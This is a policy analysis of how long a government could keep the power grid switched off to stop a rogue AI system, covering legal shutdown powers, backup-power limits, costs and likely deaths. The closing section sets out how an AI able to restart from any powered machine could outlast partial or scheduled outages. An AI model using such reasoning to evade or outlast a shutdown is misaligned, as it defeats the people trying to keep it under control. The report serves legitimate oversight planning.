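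That comparison understates the harm of a targeted cut, because it counts a data centre as one customer even if banks and hospitals across the country depend on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than the country can guard against the risks. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in data centres can endanger vital national functions. Outages in Ukraine often kept health workers from electronic records. Before closing a data centre, a government would need to know which services it supports. Even so, closing data centres would leave homes with light, heat and running water, so it should kill far fewer people than a general cut of the same length.

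Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity quickly, and that if companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. In June 2025 Texas passed a law on disconnecting large users when demand is excessive, according to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025). The law is a useful precedent for targeted cuts, but it deals with power shortages.

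Legislators have proposed powers aimed more directly at AI. In Britain, an amendment by the MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. The campaign group ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the proposal, published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. In the United States, a proposed Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, and would require companies to maintain the technical means to do it, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The company would disable the system through technical steps rather than a physical power switch, according to DW. Such an order has a practical advantage over a grid cut because a company that complies can stop the computers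 whatever is powering them.

If officials disconnected large data centres from the grid, they would have to protect everyone else's supply. After one sudden loss of data-centre demand, the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy had to reduce power plant output to avoid cascading outages, according to a Reuters report excerpted by C3. In a planned cut, operators could limit this danger by disconnecting the sites in steps.

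## How many days a deliberate shutdown could last: an estimate

A country that deliberately cut off all its grid power could probably keep it off for three to seven days in mild weather, but only one or two in hard frost. If hospitals, waterworks and food warehouses stayed on the grid, the limit in mild weather might be ten days to a month. If everyone got a few hours of power a day, it might be two to six months. These ranges are judgements, since no government has tried a shutdown like this. They are based on standards for backup power, events in Puerto Rico, Venezuela and Ukraine, and rough calculations of the cost and the deaths.

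### When a shutdown becomes intolerable

"Intolerable" could mean any of three things:

- the shutdown kills more people than officials think it will save;
- the state can no longer deliver water and food or keep order;
- the public refuses to comply.

How long a shutdown can last before it kills more people than it saves depends on the size of the threat. Suppose a shutdown has a 10% chance of averting a disaster and would kill about 3,500 people a day in a country the size of the United States, a rate based on Puerto Rico's death toll. If the disaster would kill 100,000 people, the shutdown saves 10,000 lives on average, and after three days it has killed more people than that. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the break-even point is about 29 days. For 100 million, it is nearly eight years. No country could go without power for that long, so against the extreme threats that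 supporters of a shutdown have in mind, public services would fail or the public would stop tolerating the shutdown before it reached the break-even point.

Water is the clearest test of whether the state can still provide basic services. FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023), which sets the values US officials use to judge disaster spending, puts the basic need at 25 litres per person per day, 5 for drinking and 20 for sanitation. For 330 million people, that is 8.25 billion litres a day, or 275,000 loads of a 30,000-litre tanker. Drinking water alone would take 55,000 loads a day. Tankers can supply a town, but a whole country would need too many of them, so the waterworks have to keep running.

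Water pumps wouldn't have to run for long. Americans each use about 600 litres of water a day, by FEMA's figures, so running the pumps at their normal rate for one hour a day would meet basic needs if people stored the water and little of it leaked.

Refusal to comply could mean grid staff switching districts back on, a court or parliament overturning the order, or people breaking into shops and fuel depots. The cases are a poor guide to when this would happen. Ukrainians endured three winters of severe outages, but they were under attack from Russia. Looters wrecked hundreds of shops in Maracaibo within a week, when there were almost no police on the streets.

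Few people in rich countries have experience of living without power for long. Storm Arwen cut off more than a million British customers in November 2021, but only about 40,000 were without power for over three days and nearly 4,000 for over a week, according to Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025). Even those cut off for over a week could drive to a town that had electricity.

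### How long each service lasts

Engineering standards for backup power are lower than many people would expect, and they mostly assume that help will arrive from outside.

US hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside support, but the Joint Commission, which accredits them, explains in *Emergency Generator* that they need not store 96 hours of fuel. They can plan instead to rely on contracts with fuel suppliers or to switch off part of the building. Health Facilities Management's *Emergency Management* adds that they may choose to evacuate. The Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs' *Emergency Fuel and Water Supply for Hospitals* sets a firmer minimum of 24 hours of fuel on site. In a national shutdown, every hospital would call the same suppliers at once, and evacuated patients would have nowhere better to go. A cautious estimate is therefore one day of fuel at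 many hospitals and four at the best prepared.

Telephone companies have resisted even modest requirements for backup power. A US federal order called for 24 hours of backup power at telephone exchanges and eight hours at mobile masts, according to California's utility regulator, the CPUC. Mobile companies objected to the burden, and an appeals court put the rule on hold in 2008, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Wireless companies fight FCC on backup power for cell towers*. One industry estimate put the cost at up to $15,000 per site. Even if all of the country's almost 210,000 sites had needed that much, the total would have been about $3.2 billion.

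How long tap water lasts in a blackout depends on the height of the building and the terrain. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the August 2003 blackout stopped the water pumps in buildings of more than six floors. New York's mains work largely by gravity, so people on lower floors still had water. A city that pumps its water uphill, as Caracas does, can lose its supply everywhere.

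The table assumes that no new fuel arrives. The times for fridges, sewage and cold flats come from the guidance, utility reports and cooling formula used for Ukraine.

| Service | Time it lasts without the grid | What happened in the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card payments | Minutes to hours | Confirmed in Puerto Rico and Venezuela. Ukraine's banks kept over 1,000 branches open |
| Filling stations | None without a generator | Confirmed, with waits of up to 24 hours in Maracaibo |
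| Mobile masts | Up to 8 hours | Confirmed in Puerto Rico, though the wind also broke some masts |
| Water on upper floors | Until the roof tank empties, usually hours | Confirmed in Ukraine |
| Pumped city water | Hours, or a day or two with full reservoirs | Confirmed in Caracas |
| Food in a closed fridge or full freezer | 4 hours or 2 days | Confirmed in Maracaibo, where food rotted in the heat |
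| Hospital generators | 1 to 4 days | Much longer in Puerto Rico and Ukraine, where fuel kept arriving. Shorter in Venezuela, where about half the generators failed |
| Dialysis | 2 to 3 days, the usual gap between sessions | Confirmed in Venezuela. Contradicted in Puerto Rico, where most patients kept getting treatment |
| Sewage pumping | Up to 3 days | Hardly tested, because Ukraine's pumps could catch up when the power was on |
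| Heat in a flat at −10°C | About 27 hours to reach 9°C | Kyiv's flats usually cooled more slowly, with gas stoves and some heating |

Insulin is less urgent than most of these. Most kinds keep for about four weeks at room temperature, so a patient with a month's supply can manage without a fridge unless the home gets very hot.

Everything in the table fails within about four days. Mobile phone service fails within hours, which makes the later failures harder to deal with. Where a service lasted much longer than the table predicts, someone was usually delivering diesel to it. The generator times therefore show how long a government has to organise deliveries, with most mobile masts already out of service.

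### The cost of two weeks

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in July 2026 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, works backwards from a sum of money. It estimates that hackers would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That implies a daily cost per person, which can then be applied to a whole country:

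$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) = about $143 per person per day

$143 × 330 million people × 14 days = about $660 billion

This is a little over 2% of a year's US output. Two hours at the same rate would cost more than backup power for every mobile mast in the country.

Nobody has observed a loss on this scale. GovAI calls such a blackout roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Other estimates of the value of electricity are therefore worth comparing, although they are based on much shorter or smaller outages.

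FEMA values a day without power at $199 per person. Of that, $166 is lost economic output, which FEMA calculates by multiplying each sector's share of daily output ($202 per person in total) by how far the sector depends on electricity. The other $33 is what households said they would pay to avoid an outage. Both parts are dated. The sector weights come from 1991 and put the loss in transport and warehousing at only 30% of output, which seems far too low now that computers direct both. FEMA got the household figure by simply doubling the value for a 12-hour outage from a 2003 review of surveys.

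FEMA also values a day without water at $138, sewage treatment at $66 and communications at $141. Adding these to the value for power would be wrong, because the total of $544 is well over twice what the average American produces in a day. If all output stopped and homes had no water, lost output plus the household losses from power and water would come to about $310 per person per day, or $1.4 trillion over two weeks.

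Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, asked households and firms around Chicago what they would do in a long outage, then used the answers in a model of the regional economy. In the model, outages of one, three and 14 days cost $1.8 billion, $3.7 billion and $15.2 billion. If the local utility's roughly four million customers represent about 10 million people, the first day costs $180 per person and each later day about $100. Firms cut their losses by renting generators or moving production to places that have power. In a national shutdown there would be no such places and far too few generators.

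In Puerto Rico, the daily cost of an outage seems to rise the longer it lasts. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) estimated direct losses from an island-wide outage at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30. By those figures, a day after the first two weeks costs on average about four times as much as a day during them. The increase may be real, as savings run out and businesses close for good, or it may come from extrapolating survey answers to durations that few respondents had in mind. The figures leave out deaths, repairs and knock-on losses.

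British researchers usually start from the value of lost load, the price people put on a unit of electricity they don't receive. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts it at £23,271 per megawatt-hour. Economic Insight uses a similar value, which comes to £167 per household per day, but notes that the surveys behind it covered cuts of four hours or less. It adds £111 a day for heat, light and internet access, £75 a day for cooking, £25 per weekday for disrupted work, £5 a day for health risks in vulnerable households, and a one-off £86 for spoiled food. On these figures, an ordinary household without an electric car would lose about £5,300 in two weeks, or roughly $210 per person per day at $1.30 to the pound.

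That is six times FEMA's figure for households, and it excludes business losses. It is higher partly because Economic Insight prices every day as if it were a winter weekday. The method also wouldn't work in a national shutdown. It values lost heat and light at the price of a hotel room, and a closed supermarket at the time it takes customers to reach another one, but hotels would have no power either, and other supermarkets would be closed.

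| Estimate | Cost per person per day | 330 million people for 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Lab, Chicago area, 14 days | $109 | $500 billion |
| Baik and colleagues, Puerto Rico, 14 days | $112 | $520 billion |
| GovAI | $143 | $660 billion |
| FEMA, electricity only | $199 | $920 billion |
| Economic Insight, households only | $210 | $970 billion |
| Lloyd's, shorter version | $690 | $3.2 trillion |

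The other estimates fall between $500 billion and $1 trillion. The Lloyd's figure is much higher because its modellers counted losses over five years and assumed that hackers had destroyed generators.

Economists disagree about whether such estimates are too high or too low. Bloomberg's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) describes an analysis in which RMI, a clean-energy nonprofit, argues that the usual methods miss losses that compound while the grid is down, such as spoiled medicine and transport delays far outside the blacked-out area. But Koichiro Ito, an economist at the University of Chicago who studied a 2025 blackout in Chile, points out that some of the lost activity can move to the following days. That probably matters a lot for a one-day outage and much less for two weeks, since a family can postpone one trip to a restaurant but won't make up for 14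 missed days.

A rich government could borrow $660 billion, or even twice that. The cost is a strong reason to keep a shutdown short, but it is unlikely to force the government to end one in the first few weeks.

### How many people might die

The best evidence for a death rate is Puerto Rico, where the average household was without power for 84 days up to the end of 2017 and the official estimate of excess deaths is 2,975.

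3.3 million people × 84 days = about 277 million person-days without power

2,975 deaths ÷ 277 million = about 1.1 deaths per 100,000 person-days

Two weeks without power for 330 million people is 4.6 billion person-days, which gives about 50,000 extra deaths. Around 120,000 Americans die in an ordinary two weeks, so deaths would rise by roughly 40%.

The Puerto Rican death count runs to the end of February 2018, but the figure for days without power runs only to December. Counting only the roughly 2,100 excess deaths up to December would lower the rate to 0.8 and the toll to 35,000. Extending the days without power to February instead would give a rate of about 0.9 and a toll of just over 40,000. Both corrections are small compared with the other uncertainties.

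Two short blackouts of undamaged grids provide a check. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in New York City in August 2003, a rise of 28%. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths in Spain in April 2025 with a forecast built on 15 years of daily records. It found 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, while Spanish officials had confirmed seven.

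| Outage | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per 100,000 person-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, 2003 | about 90 | 8 to 16 million | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 (28 to 300) | about 19 million | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.6) |
| Puerto Rico, to December 2017 | about 2,100 | 277 million | 0.8 |

The rates agree surprisingly well, but some of that is surely luck, and the Spanish result is uncertain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Portugal, nor in Spain once they counted the whole week. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

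Evidence from Tokyo is also mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths in the three days after a typhoon cut off power there in 2019, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage in the same metropolitan area had little effect on mortality.

The estimate of 50,000 could be far too high, because Puerto Rico's toll includes deaths from storm damage. Fewer people should also die per day without power if the government has time to prepare.

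The estimate could also be far too low, because it is based on the assumptions that the fourteenth day is no worse than the first and that help arrives from outside. About half a million Americans need dialysis, for example, and people who stop treatment usually die within a week or two. If clinics across the country closed for 14 days, several hundred thousand of these patients could die, many times the whole estimate. Help from the mainland protected most of Puerto Rico's dialysis patients, but a country that had blacked out all its states at once would have no such help.

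Accidents with improvised light and heat would add to the death toll. In Spain and Portugal, where the power was off for about ten hours in mild weather, such accidents caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported, according to Konstantinoudis and Riou. Many more candles and badly placed generators would be in use by the second week.

A two-week shutdown in mild weather could therefore plausibly cause from perhaps 10,000 to several hundred thousand deaths. The toll would depend mostly on whether hospitals, dialysis clinics and waterworks kept their power.

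### Three kinds of shutdown, in mild weather and in frost

The table gives the range of days within which each kind of shutdown would probably become intolerable, either because the state could no longer deliver or because the public would no longer comply. "Mild" means roughly 10 to 25°C outdoors, and "frost" means −10°C or colder.

| Kind of shutdown | Mild weather | Frost | Assumption that matters most |
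| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss of supply for everyone | 3 to 7 days | 1 to 2 days | Fuel keeps reaching hospitals and waterworks |
| Total loss for homes, with critical loads supplied | 10 to 30 days | 2 to 5 days | Food keeps reaching shops, and people have somewhere warm to sleep |
| Scheduled outages, with 4 to 6 hours of power a day | 60 to 180 days | 14 to 60 days | The timetable holds, and heating plants run all day |

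The range for a total loss follows fairly directly from how long each service lasts without power. By the fourth day, hospitals that have had no deliveries are out of fuel and sewage is backing up. In Maracaibo, looting had begun by about that point. Lasting seven days would require a fuel operation at least as good as Puerto Rico's, run without telephones. In freezing weather, flats become dangerously cold in about a day, and their pipes begin to freeze on the second or third.

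Keeping critical loads on the grid prevents the worst of this in mild weather. Taps run on the lower floors, ambulances respond to calls and dialysis continues. Homes still have no working lights, cookers, fridges or lifts, so people depend on shops for food they can eat cold. Supplying that food would require power for warehouses, bakeries, supermarkets and their tills, which are far more numerous than the protected hospitals. If an operator can't power these sites without also powering the streets around them, either some homes will keep their electricity or people will run short of food.

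The upper limit of 30 days is the least certain number in the table. Puerto Ricans went much longer without power at home and public order held, which suggests a higher limit. But they had help from the mainland and could blame a hurricane. A government that chose to cut the power would need the same patience from people who could see that the power plants still worked.

Protecting critical loads helps much less in freezing weather. Even if a district heating plant runs all day, many blocks of flats need electricity for their own pumps to circulate the hot water, and home gas boilers need it for their pumps and controls. Households with a wood stove could hold out for weeks, but most city flats don't have one, so the limit there would depend on how many people the authorities could house in heated buildings. Ukraine's warming centres could never house more than a small fraction of a city's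 population overnight.

Scheduled outages can go on longer than other kinds of shutdown because people can fit much of daily life into a few hours of power. The best evidence is again from Ukraine, where the average household was without electricity for about ten hours a day in late 2022 and outages of up to 18 hours were routine by January 2026. Four to six hours of power a day is at the harsh end of what Ukrainians have experienced, but it is several times as long as the water pumps need to run to meet the basic requirement. NERA found that the value people place on avoiding a cut depends on its length, the season and whether they had notice, so a government that kept changing the timetable would lose part of the benefit of scheduling.

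The 60-day limit for scheduled outages in freezing weather is based on Kyiv, which got through the winter of 2026. But hundreds of thousands of residents had left, and about half the city's apartment blocks still had heat at the worst moments. If those residents had had nowhere to go, 60 days would look optimistic.

The mild-weather ranges would not hold in a heatwave, especially for old people on upper floors. New York's local outages of July 1999 and July 2006 both came during heatwaves, when air conditioners push up demand, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

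### Two reasons to plan for fewer days

Power has to be back before the limit, so the restart time must be subtracted from the estimated range. Spain and Portugal took 12 to 16 hours to restart in 2025, according to the IEA, and Britain's standard allows up to five days. If a total loss of power becomes intolerable on day seven and the restart takes five days, the restart has to be ordered by day two. Keeping critical loads on the grid would shorten the restart.

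The other difficulty is that the shutdowns people could bear longest are the least useful against an AI system. During scheduled outages, every computer in a district can restart when the power returns, and laptops and backup batteries can recharge for the next outage. Computers at protected sites would keep running throughout. Officials could count on the longer ranges only if they first disconnected the networks or found another way to keep the AI system from using the hours with power. Against a system that could restart from any machine with power, they would have to cut all power, which they could sustain for a few days.
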